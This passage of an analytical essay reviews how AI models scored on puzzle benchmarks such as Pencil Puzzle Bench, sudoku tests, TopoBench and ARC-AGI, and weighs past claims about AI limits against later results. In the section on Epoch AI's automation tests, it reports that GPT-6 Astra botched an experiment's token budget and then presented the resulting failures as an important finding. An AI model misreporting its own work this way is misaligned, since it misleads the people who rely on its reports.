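| Low | 2.3% | 10.0% of 30 |
| Medium | 9.3% | 23.3% of 30 |
| High | 20.7% | 36.7% of 30 |
| Maximum | 27.0% | 56.0% of 84 |

On direct answers, GPT-5.2 went from solving one puzzle to solving 81, or 27.0%. That score may be too low, because 35% of the requests at maximum effort failed before the model returned anything. All of these failures came after one to four hours, which suggests a time limit on OpenAI's servers. About 42% of the returned answers were correct, though the puzzles that timed out were probably harder than average.

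The 27.0% and 56.0% scores come from different sets of puzzles, so the difference between them can't be credited entirely to feedback. The paper gives inconsistent sizes for the second set, but *Pencil Puzzle Benchmark* (2026), the announcement from Waugh's company, Approximate Labs, gives it as 84 puzzles. GPT-5.2 solved 20.2% of those puzzles with direct answers. With feedback, it scored 36 points higher, solving 30 more puzzles.

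Waugh argues that feedback helps most when a model is poor at direct answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fits this pattern. Without extended thinking, it solved 0.3% of puzzles directly and 30% with feedback. With extended thinking, feedback raised its score only from 28.6% to 33.3% on the 84 puzzles. GPT-5.2 does not fit the pattern, because it gained most from feedback at maximum effort, where its direct answers were already best, and gained nothing without reasoning. Timeouts and other technical errors affected 28% to 50% of the multi-turn runs for these two models, so small differences between their scores are unreliable.

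Only 14 of the 51 models scored above 10% in either version, and models released before late 2024 scored at or near zero. The best Chinese open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) reached 6%. Of the puzzles, 49% were not solved by any model.

### From 56% to 97.6%

According to a copy of the benchmark's leaderboard, the top score then rose to 70.2% with GPT-5.4, 83.3% with GPT-5.5 and 97.6% with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. These percentages correspond to 59, 70 and 82 puzzles out of 84. No whole number of solved puzzles out of 30, 60 or 300 gives 70.2% or 97.6%, so these are very probably multi-turn scores on the same 84 puzzles as GPT-5.2's 56.0% (47 puzzles).

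If so, they should not be compared with the 27.0% for direct answers. The 84 puzzles are also unevenly spread across puzzle types. They appear to combine a set of 30 puzzles of only four types with a set of 60 with three of every type. The two sets must share six puzzles to total 84, so the four types in the smaller set account for 36 of the 84, while sudoku accounts for only three.

Still, the rise from 47 to 82 solved puzzles within months is far too large to be chance. The March result was therefore not a lasting limit on language models with feedback.

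### Ordinary sudoku

GPT-5.2 also had the best score on the sudoku puzzles in Waugh's main set, solving five of 15 (33.3%). Waugh took this as a sign that even a familiar puzzle remained hard for the best models. But with so few puzzles, solving one more would have raised the score to 40%. Some of the 15 may also be larger than 9×9, since the rules in the paper allow a grid of any width.

Earlier results were worse. In 2025 researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder tested language models on 6×6 sudoku and asked them to explain their solutions. The models often failed to solve the puzzles, and their explanations were worse than their solving. Somenzi, one of the researchers, told CNET that an OpenAI reasoning model at one point answered a question with the weather forecast for Denver. Poor explanations are a problem for anyone who needs to know why an answer is right, but they are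 weaker evidence about how a model found the answer, because a model's skill at explaining can differ from its skill at solving. In Nam and McClelland's study, GPT-3 explained a technique correctly and then often failed to apply it.

*Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (2025) reports that five language models solved no 9×9 puzzles, although they got between 20% and 45% of the cells right. Two of the models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, attempted 1,000 puzzles, while the three reasoning models attempted only ten. The prompt told them not to use backtracking and to use human solving techniques instead. Ordinary programs rely on backtracking when a puzzle is hard, so the zeros don't show what the reasoning models could have done if they had been free to choose their method.

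GPT-5 did much better in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), where it solved all five "trivial" sudokus, none of the five "easy" ones, all five "normal" ones and four of the five "hard" ones. It wrote an average of about 800 tokens on the easy puzzles and 18,000 on the hard ones. A model that can solve hard sudokus should be able to solve easy ones, so it probably failed the easy ones because it wrote so little or because the test was faulty.

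The conditions of these tests differ so much that the scores do not form a trend line:

| Source | Model | Puzzles and conditions | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karasawa and Ichikawa | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 handmade puzzles, one digit per turn, about 8,000 tokens | 4% |
| *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* | GPT-5 | 5 "hard" puzzles | 80% |
| Waugh | GPT-5.2, maximum effort | 15 puzzles | 33.3% |
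| Orvalho and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 200 puzzles shown as pictures, told only whether each answer was valid | 22.5% |
| Davis and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 50 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, up to 100,000 tokens | 68% |

The row for GPT-5.5 is especially informative because the model scored 83.3% on Pencil Puzzle Bench, where it received boards as text and could check its moves. In Utsho and colleagues' tests, only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking solved any sudokus, and only at the easiest of several difficulty levels. Depending on which result they saw, a forecaster could have concluded that language models were hopeless at sudoku or had nearly mastered it.

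### Loops, bridges and symmetry

Some puzzles have rules that apply to the whole board, such as "the line must form a single loop". *TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on six kinds of puzzle with rules about connections, symmetry and lines of sight. There are 50 puzzles of each kind at each of three difficulty levels. The models had no tools and could write up to 100,000 tokens.

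GPT-5 mini at high effort did best on the hard level, solving 24% of the puzzles. It solved about half of the hard puzzles of one kind and 44% of two other kinds. No model solved any medium or hard puzzles in Loopy (also called slitherlink) or in Galaxies, where the solver divides the grid into regions that each look the same when rotated 180 degrees.

The study tested no flagship models, so the 24% did not measure the best that language models could do in March 2026. In Waugh's test that month, GPT-5.2 at high effort solved a third of the slitherlink puzzles. Galaxies seems to have been harder. The full-size GPT-5 also solved none of the normal or hard Galaxies puzzles in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*.

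To find out why models failed, Maniparambil and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3.2 the first part of a correct solution to a Bridges puzzle, sometimes with an error added, and asked it to finish. Following a wrong line of play from the first move cut its accuracy by 21 points, and a single illegal move cut it by 11. Adding failed attempts that had already been abandoned made no difference. The model's own failed solutions often repeated reasoning but rarely contained illegal moves, so anyone who only counted errors would have misidentified the cause of failure.

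The layout of the input mattered even more. Language models read a grid as a single stream of tokens, and a token can cover parts of two neighboring cells. Two rows of equal length may then have different numbers of tokens, which makes it hard to tell which cells are in the same column. When the researchers wrote each cell as a separate number, Gemini 3 Flash's score on Bridges rose from 58% to 95%, averaged over the three levels. On Galaxies it rose from 5% to 37%. But the new layout made some other puzzles harder, and DeepSeek's score on Undead fell from 44% to 18%.

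They conclude that the models' main difficulty is extracting the rules' consequences from the grid, not reasoning about them. The layout results support this for some puzzles. But in a further test, DeepSeek solved only 25 of 50 hard Bridges puzzles with tools that accurately tracked the board and reported the remaining options, up from 20 without them.

Newer models still show both weaknesses. In October 2026, Davis and colleagues asked three of them to mark the shortest path through 50 mazes, each 30×30. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each solved 26% of the mazes, and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 12%. Each model returned 16 to 18 badly formed grids, almost always because a row had 29 characters instead of 30. But the most common mistake was a reasoning error, in which the path reached the goal but was longer than necessary.

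### Why the scores rose

The best-supported finding is that longer reasoning improves scores. GPT-5.2 solved 81 times as many puzzles at maximum reasoning effort as it did with no reasoning, with no other change to the model. This fits the theorems about writing out intermediate steps.

Newer models also did better at the same effort setting, but sometimes only a little. At medium effort, GPT-5 solved 6.0% of Waugh's puzzles directly, GPT-5.1 solved 7.7% and GPT-5.2 solved 9.3%. Claude Opus, with extended thinking, improved much more, from 6.0% for version 4.5 to 27.3% for version 4.6. These comparisons cannot separate the effects of scale, training and the amount of reasoning, because a new version may differ in all three. The evidence for scale alone is particularly weak, since companies rarely disclose the size of their models.

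Feedback clearly helped GPT-5.2, but the multi-turn version also gave the model many chances to reason and start over. The median attempt across all models took 29 turns, and the longest took 1,221 turns and more than 14 hours. Splitting the work into turns may also have avoided some of the timeouts that ended direct answers. A version with the same number of turns but no rule checks would show how much the checks contributed.

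A measure of how repetitive the solution is accounted for 39% of the variation in solve rates, while the number of moves accounted for only 9%. Long solutions with a regular pattern were therefore often easier than short irregular ones. A simple model of compounding errors does not explain these results well, because puzzles with more moves should have been much harder if a constant risk of error on each move were the main problem.

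It is harder to assess whether the models have trained on the puzzles. Waugh argues that they are unlikely to have seen the solutions, because the Japanese puzzle community that supplied the puzzles considers it bad manners to post them. That was a good argument in March 2026, but the benchmark's release weakened it. The code page, Approximate Labs' *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), offers 62,231 puzzles with solutions and software for training models on them. Its example training setup loads the 300 test puzzles.

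GPT-5.4 is unlikely to have benefited from the released solutions, because its version date is March 5, three days after the announcement. Its 70.2% is therefore fairly good evidence of improvement without them, though OpenAI could have trained it on similar puzzles from elsewhere. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 came later, and there is no public evidence on whether their developers used the data.

Sudoku-Bench has a similar problem by design. Sakana AI released more than 2,000 hours of transcripts from expert solvers on the YouTube channel Cracking the Cryptic so that others could train reasoning models on them. Early attempts had limited success. If a later model learns from these transcripts how to find break-ins, it will still have a real ability, provided it can also find them in puzzles the experts never solved on video. New variants appear online every day, so researchers could test this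 with puzzles newer than the model.

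## Earlier and wider claims that a reasoning task was out of reach

Decades before anyone trained a neural network on sudoku, researchers were arguing about what such networks could not do. These older disputes are useful because more of them are now settled, sometimes in the doubters' favor.

### Perceptrons and XOR

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT studied one of the simplest kinds of neural network. Its output unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise.

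A standard example of what such a unit cannot do is XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. With weights w₁ and w₂, the unit would have to meet four conditions:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ θ.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ > θ.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ > θ.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

If w₁ and w₂ are each greater than θ, their sum is greater than 2θ. Since θ is not negative, the sum is also greater than θ. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights works.

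A hidden layer, a layer of units between the inputs and the output, removes the limit. One hidden unit can output 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, which means at least one input is 1, and another can output 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, which means both are. The output unit subtracts the second unit's output from the first's and outputs 1 if the result is above 0.5, which happens only when exactly one input is 1.

The perceptrons that Minsky and Papert analyzed in 1969 had a layer of fixed detectors in front of the output unit. Their theorems, which still hold, concern how much of a picture individual detectors must cover. For example, to determine whether a picture has an odd number of black dots, a perceptron needs at least one detector that covers the whole picture. XOR is the same problem for a picture with only two possible dots.

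In the book, Minsky and Papert also gave their "intuitive judgment" that the extension to many layers would be "sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting this an important research problem. Nobody then had a good way to train hidden layers. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, which traces an error back through the layers, and showed that it could learn XOR and other small problems. In the 1988 edition Minsky and Papert still doubted that such methods would scale up. They were wrong, since nearly all of today's AI consists of networks with many layers.

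*Perceptrons* proved limits on what single-layer perceptrons can compute, and offered only as a guess the view that extending them to multiple layers would be fruitless. People who cite the book as a proof that neural networks were a dead end treat that guess as if it had been proved too.

### Simon and Dreyfus on chess

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked this and other forecasts in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). He pointed out that eight years later, "no chess program can play even amateur chess". In 1967 the chess program Mac Hack beat Dreyfus.

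Dreyfus later said that he had been describing the programs of 1965 and had never predicted that computers could not play chess. His sentence was in the present tense, but it was part of an argument about limits. He thought that people notice the promising part of a position without examining it move by move, whereas a computer has to count out the possibilities, which multiply too fast. If each player has about 30 legal moves, looking ahead three moves by each side means examining 30⁶ = 729 million positions. A reader in 1965 could reasonably have taken this as a reason to expect programs to stay weak.

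IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second, so 729 million would have taken it less than four seconds. Dreyfus may well have been right about how people play chess, but a machine did not have to play the same way to win.

On the forecast in dispute at the time, though, Dreyfus was right and Simon was wrong by thirty years.

### Chollet's tests of new tasks

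François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can increase skill by adding training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, and designed ARC-AGI-1 to do this. HRM later scored well on the test. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after a change that the solver has to apply to a new grid. In an easy puzzle, the change might be to color in every enclosed area. The change differs from puzzle to puzzle, so remembering old puzzles should help little.

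Chollet expected language models to do badly. In his view they store patterns from their training data and recombine them, and training on more data enlarges the store without helping on a task that nothing in it fits. The early scores supported him, but the later ones rose quickly:

| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o | 5% |
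| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Preview of OpenAI's o3 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2, private set | Best competition entry | 24% |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2, public set | GPT-5.2 in a harness by the startup Poetiq | 75% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2, private set | Best competition entry | 91.25% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Every leading model | Below 1% |
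| May 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The ARC-AGI-3 scores come from ARC Prize's own harness. Each version of the test was meant to be hard for the models of its time, so scores fall back toward zero whenever a new version appears.

ARC-AGI-2 has the same format as the first version but harder puzzles. ARC Prize reported a best result of 24% in its 2025 competition, where systems run offline on limited hardware. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that in the same month a commercial model reached 75% on the public puzzles for under $8 per puzzle. Anyone who followed only the competition would have thought the test was still far from solved.

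ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games that come with no rules and no stated goal. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people, so a system that finishes a game inefficiently loses points. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that no leading model scored even 1% at the launch in March 2026, and that the organizers took this as a sign of how far AI was from human adaptability. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* then reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Leading models' scores stayed below 1% for a few months.

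ARC Prize released the results of its 2026 competition on December 4. Yi-Chia Chen won on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25% on the private puzzles (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Three other teams also passed the 85% threshold for the Grand Prize, which nobody had won before (EconoTimes, *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026). The best competition entry on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%, and the $700,000 Grand Prize for that version remains unclaimed.

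*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading entries, which scored 87.22% and 75.56% on the two public leaderboards. The system uses an open language model and has no internet access. For ARC-AGI-2, several copies of the model each write programs that might turn the "before" grids into the "after" grids, test them on the examples, and pass the results to another copy to revise. For ARC-AGI-3, each copy tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the ideas it has ruled out. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, so it could learn about a game only from its notes and context.

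### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 scores depended on the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness. With two settings changed, it scored 38.3% and wrote a sixth as many tokens.

The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work the game out again each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and summarized the history when it grew too long.

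OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but it uses these settings in its own products, and they contain no hints about the games. A person who forgot every plan after each move would also play badly. OpenAI estimated from the gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, so the model's 38.3% is much closer to ordinary human play than the 13.3% score suggests.

ARC Prize's reason for using a plain harness was that it makes comparisons fairer and weaknesses easier to see. It now reports results from both kinds. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, while the "provider adapter" also preserves the model's reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for different levels of reasoning effort:

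| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, for $48,090 | 98.4%, for $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, for $40,705 | 99.9%, for $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, for $26,098 | 98.6%, for $17,332 |

More reasoning per move raised the score by 24 points in the standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter. A likely explanation is that the extra reasoning mostly helped the model reconstruct what it had worked out on earlier moves, which the adapter made unnecessary.

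In December the gaps between scores with and without the adapter were still large. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard harness and 100% with the adapter, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. Claude Fable 5.2 beat both in the standard harness, with 81.2%, so the choice of harness can change which company appears to be ahead.

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) gives the harness too much credit. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, while GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 38.3% with its reasoning preserved. The two tests used different games, but the comparison suggests that the newer model was much better at this kind of game, even with a worse memory.

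### What changed Chollet's mind

Chollet revised his view in December 2024, when he announced the score of the o3 preview. He wrote that o3, unlike earlier GPT models, could adapt to tasks it had never encountered, and that people would have to update their intuitions about AI. In 2025 he said he had shortened his estimate of the time to artificial general intelligence from about ten years to about five.

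Chollet argued that o3's progress came from a new idea, and that more computation for GPT-4 would not have produced the result. He guessed that o3 searches through possible chains of thought while it works on a puzzle. OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese described the o-series models more simply, as language models trained with reinforcement learning. Chollet also denied that o3 was a general intelligence, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He proposed that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

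Chollet's distinction has some support. GPT-4.5, a very large model without extended reasoning, scored only about 10% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2025. If his claim was that making the models of 2019 to 2023 bigger would not be enough, it has held up fairly well. But many people took away the broader message that systems built on language models would not adapt to new tasks. On ARC-AGI-1, that stopped being true six months after he helped launch a million-dollar prize to draw attention to the benchmark. The same happened to Kambhampati and colleagues' argument about planning when o1 appeared.

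Chollet and his co-authors proposed a new limit in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). They credited much of the year's progress to "refinement loops", in which a system repeatedly uses feedback to improve an answer, but judged that the reasoning of leading models remained "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage", meaning that models reason well only about subjects their training covered. The later ARC-AGI-3 scores appear to count against this. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games, wrote them down in its own shorthand and needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. However, 25 of the games are public, so companies may have trained their models on similar ones.

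ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027, which Faisal describes as a test of whether AI can come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. A new version is consistent with the definition Chollet stated in advance. But inventing ideas is not obviously easy for ordinary people, so a model's failure at it might be weaker evidence of how far AI is from human ability than failure on the earlier versions was.

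### SimpleBench

SimpleBench is a multiple-choice test of more than 200 questions about everyday situations, many of them trick questions. Its website has the subtitle "Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models", but the words "Still Surpasses" are now crossed out. So is the statement that people outperform every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%.

The human score was 83.7%, averaged over nine people. With so few people, a gap of 1.8 points was already too small to show that people did better than models, and striking out the claim is weak evidence that they now do worse. The next sentence on the site, which is not struck out, is the conclusion that the knowledge and approximate reasoning of language models are "not always enough to answer basic questions just yet".

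### Eighteen months of forecasts

Forecasts with numbers and dates are easier to score than claims about what AI can never do. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts by several groups, and Todd's own, with what happened over 18 months. Some of the forecasts cover FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems with answers that a program can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. Others cover the "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that AI can complete 80% of the time.

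| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
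| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open math problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd calculates that what they expected within six months took between six and 18 months.

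Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was higher than most people's but still 62 points too low. One reason Todd gives is that when scores grow by a steady ratio, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees a gain of two points and expects two more next year will therefore guess far too low. The ratio must fall near the top, since no score can exceed 100%. Todd also could not tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and guessed about halfway between the old trend and the new one.

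The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the researchers' median forecast was 2054, but OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than two years later. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress of this kind in July 2025, Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

Forecasters did not underestimate everything. Todd and most others expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and there has been none. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in combined revenue for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

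A different group forecast test scores much more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey of 421 people, most of whom had found it through a newsletter and posts about AI. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were a little too high for one programming test (88% against 80.9%) and too low for a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%). They expected leading AI companies to reach $16 billion in yearly revenue, about half the actual $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's biggest problem, roughly three times the actual share.

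So the median respondent's FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 was higher than Todd's August 2025 forecast for the end of 2026. These respondents were unusual in that half of them thought machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their result shows that the pace of 2025 was predictable, but a forecaster would have needed to know in advance which group to listen to.

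Earlier studies also had mixed results. An analysis for Open Philanthropy of a forecasting tournament with cash prizes found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated other measures, such as the amount of computation and the number of papers. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* revisited a survey in which 352 AI experts predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. It judged their forecasts "just right" overall, although AI could not yet fold laundry, which was one of the milestones.

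### Forecasts that came too early

Simon and Newell also predicted in 1957 that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem within ten years. Respondents to the 2024 survey expected a major mathematical discovery by AI around 2054. AI made several in 2026, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The best-known recent failed prediction is Geoffrey Hinton's. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than they did within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Like Dreyfus, he narrowed a statement that had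 become famous, and both men had some justification. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, so Hinton's forecast about that task was a poor guide to whether hospitals would still need radiologists.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks Hinton's forecast as missed, along with three forecasts for 2025: that AI would write 90% of code, that it would be smarter than any human, and that AI agents would join the workforce. Of the five forecasts the site has settled, the only one that came true was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The site collects the "loudest" predictions, so this one-in-five success rate does not apply to AI optimists in general. But a person who believed every confident announcement would often have been wrong, even in a period when most forecasters expected too little of AI.

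### Limits that remained in late 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tried to automate its own work by giving models tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects. It grades the results by the standards it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the best models met 65% of those standards on average.

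A task counts as automated only at 100%, because below that someone has to find and fix the errors. The models did well at programming and data analysis, and worse at tasks that depend on judgment. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other language models. It set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported this as an important finding about what those models could do. Human researchers have made much the same mistake with sudoku.

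Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that newer models had still not met the employee standard on any task a month later. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* reports that the best agent in mid-2026 completed 4.17% of freelance projects to a standard a client would pay for. That agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which several stronger models have since replaced.

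These limits are real, and they matter more than a failure at a puzzle because they concern work that people are paid to do. But they are measurements, and Epoch AI presents them that way. Hong and colleagues expect AI to take over more of the tasks as it improves.

### Why there is no clean base rate

A forecaster judging a new claim that AI cannot do something would like to know how often such claims have been wrong. Nobody can give a reliable number, partly because a claim with no deadline can be settled in only one direction. A good novel by an AI would refute the claim "AI will never write a good novel", but no amount of waiting can confirm it. Every undated claim of this kind that has been settled is therefore false. Similarly, an undated prediction that AI will one day write a good novel can only be settled as true.

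Claims with a deadline have a fair chance of turning out right or wrong, but people remember the wrong ones better. Suppose experts make 100 claims that AI will not do a certain task within five years, and 60 of them hold. Suppose also that writers later retell 30 of the 40 that failed, because an expert's mistake makes a good story, and only 3 of the 60 that held. The failure rate among the retold claims is then 30 out of 33, or 91%, when the true rate is 40%. Collections of failed optimistic forecasts have the same bias in the other direction.

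Many claims are too vague to score. Marcus, for example, has called general intelligence a remote prospect for models like Claude, and no test result would oblige him to say he was wrong. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls the model impressive but denies that its ARC-AGI score proves general intelligence. He also feels vindicated, because the model builds the kind of symbolic description of the world that he had long said AI would need. He has some grounds for this, but anyone who counted it as a success for him would also have to decide how to score his view that language models were the wrong route to such abilities.

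People also restate their claims after the claims fail. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains of a "neverending shell game" in which skeptics say that nobody ever doubted AI could do whatever it has just done, and that they will take notice when it does the next thing. Aaronson, a computer scientist, recalls that twenty years earlier many of his colleagues said they would panic when AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. Optimists do something similar when they postpone the date of a failed forecast without changing the rest of it.

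Some honest restatements still distort the record. Epoch AI removed the task of making a basic chart from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. This is sensible for a test of what remains to be automated. But if tasks are removed once AI can do them, the test will show AI failing as long as any tasks remain.

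## What the cases share and how a forecaster can weigh a new claim

A forecaster who has no reliable base rate can still compare the cases one by one. The table lists the main cases and how long each claim lasted before a later system did the task.

| Claim | Kind | What the evidence covered | Later result | Time taken | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that count out moves will stay weak at chess (a common reading of Dreyfus, 1965) | Measurement, used as an argument about limits | Programs of 1965 | Mac Hack beat Dreyfus, and Deep Blue beat the world champion | 2 years and 32 years | Much faster search |
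| Perceptrons with many layers would be "sterile" (Minsky and Papert, 1969) | Prediction, published beside proofs | Perceptrons with one trainable layer | Networks with hidden layers learned XOR | 17 years | A practical way to train hidden layers |
| Language models will not adapt to new tasks (Chollet, 2019) | Prediction | Models without long reasoning | A preview of o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 | 5 years | Training to reason at length |
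| SATNet cannot learn sudoku from pictures without leaked labels (Chang and colleagues, 2020) | Measurement | One network with its original training method | A repaired SATNet solved 64.8% | 1 year | Grouping the pictures before training |
| A transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰ (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) | Proof | Inputs of every length, no written steps | Still holds | – | – |
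| Writing out steps will not rescue language models on long calculations (Dziri and colleagues, 2023) | Prediction from measurements | GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 | GPT-5 got 97.8% of a different set of multiplications right | About 2 years | Training to reason at length |
| Language models cannot plan without an outside checker (Kambhampati and colleagues, February 2024) | Prediction from measurements | Models up to GPT-4, mostly on small problems | o1-preview solved 97.8% of small Blocksworld problems | 7 months | Training to reason at length |
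| Reasoning models may face "fundamental barriers" (Apple, June 2025) | Prediction from measurements | Models from early 2025, no tools, the whole solution in one answer | Partly overtaken: other systems solved the small river puzzles and a 20-disk tower | Less than a year | A different model, and a harness that asked for one move at a time |
| Language models score 0% on Sudoku-Extreme (Wang and colleagues, June 2025) | Measurement, which Pathway later used against the architecture | Three models from early 2025, one limited to about 8,000 tokens | GPT-6 Astra solved 68% of a sample | 16 months | Newer models and up to 100,000 tokens |
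| No leading model reaches 1% on ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize, March 2026) | Measurement | Leading models in a plain harness | GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% | 6 months | A newer model |
| Networks cannot certify their answers and will keep breaking rules on unfamiliar puzzles (Kong and colleagues, 2026) | True almost by definition, plus a prediction | Published networks | The point about certificates holds, and the prediction is unsettled | – | – |
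| No model does Epoch AI's work to the standard of its staff (October 2026) | Measurement | Leading models | Newer models also failed in November | – | – |

In most of these cases, researchers measured a real failure, and then they or their readers treated it as a lasting limit. The measurements have mostly proved correct, apart from faulty tests such as Apple's impossible river crossings, but the predictions have been much less accurate. Where a later language model did the task, it usually did so between six months and two years after the claim, though Chollet's claim lasted five years.

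On multiplication, planning and the first set of ARC puzzles, only the model that succeeded had learned to reason at length before answering. The critics had in effect assumed that companies would keep training models the same way. On Sudoku-Extreme and ARC-AGI-3, some of the failing models could already reason at length, so the improvement came from better models, more generous conditions or both.

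Nobody has overturned any of the proofs. Minsky and Papert guessed wrong about many-layer networks, but anyone who bet in 1970 that such networks would achieve little within ten years would have won. Simon and Hinton predicted that AI would advance sooner than it did, so a forecaster can't assume that AI will soon do something just because somebody says it cannot.

The table also makes the later systems look slightly better than they should, because GPT-4.1 mini had much more help with the 20-disk tower than Apple gave the models it tested.

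### Questions for a new claim

These questions would have separated the stronger claims in the table from the weaker ones:

| Question | The claim is stronger if | The claim is weaker if |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a proof, a measurement or a prediction? | The author predicts failure by a date, for a reason that should still apply then | A result about present models, or about endlessly long inputs, stands in for a prediction |
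| Which conditions does it cover? | Models failed even with long working, code and feedback | Models had to answer at once or ran out of tokens |
| How old were the models? | They were the best available when the author made the claim | They were a year or more behind |
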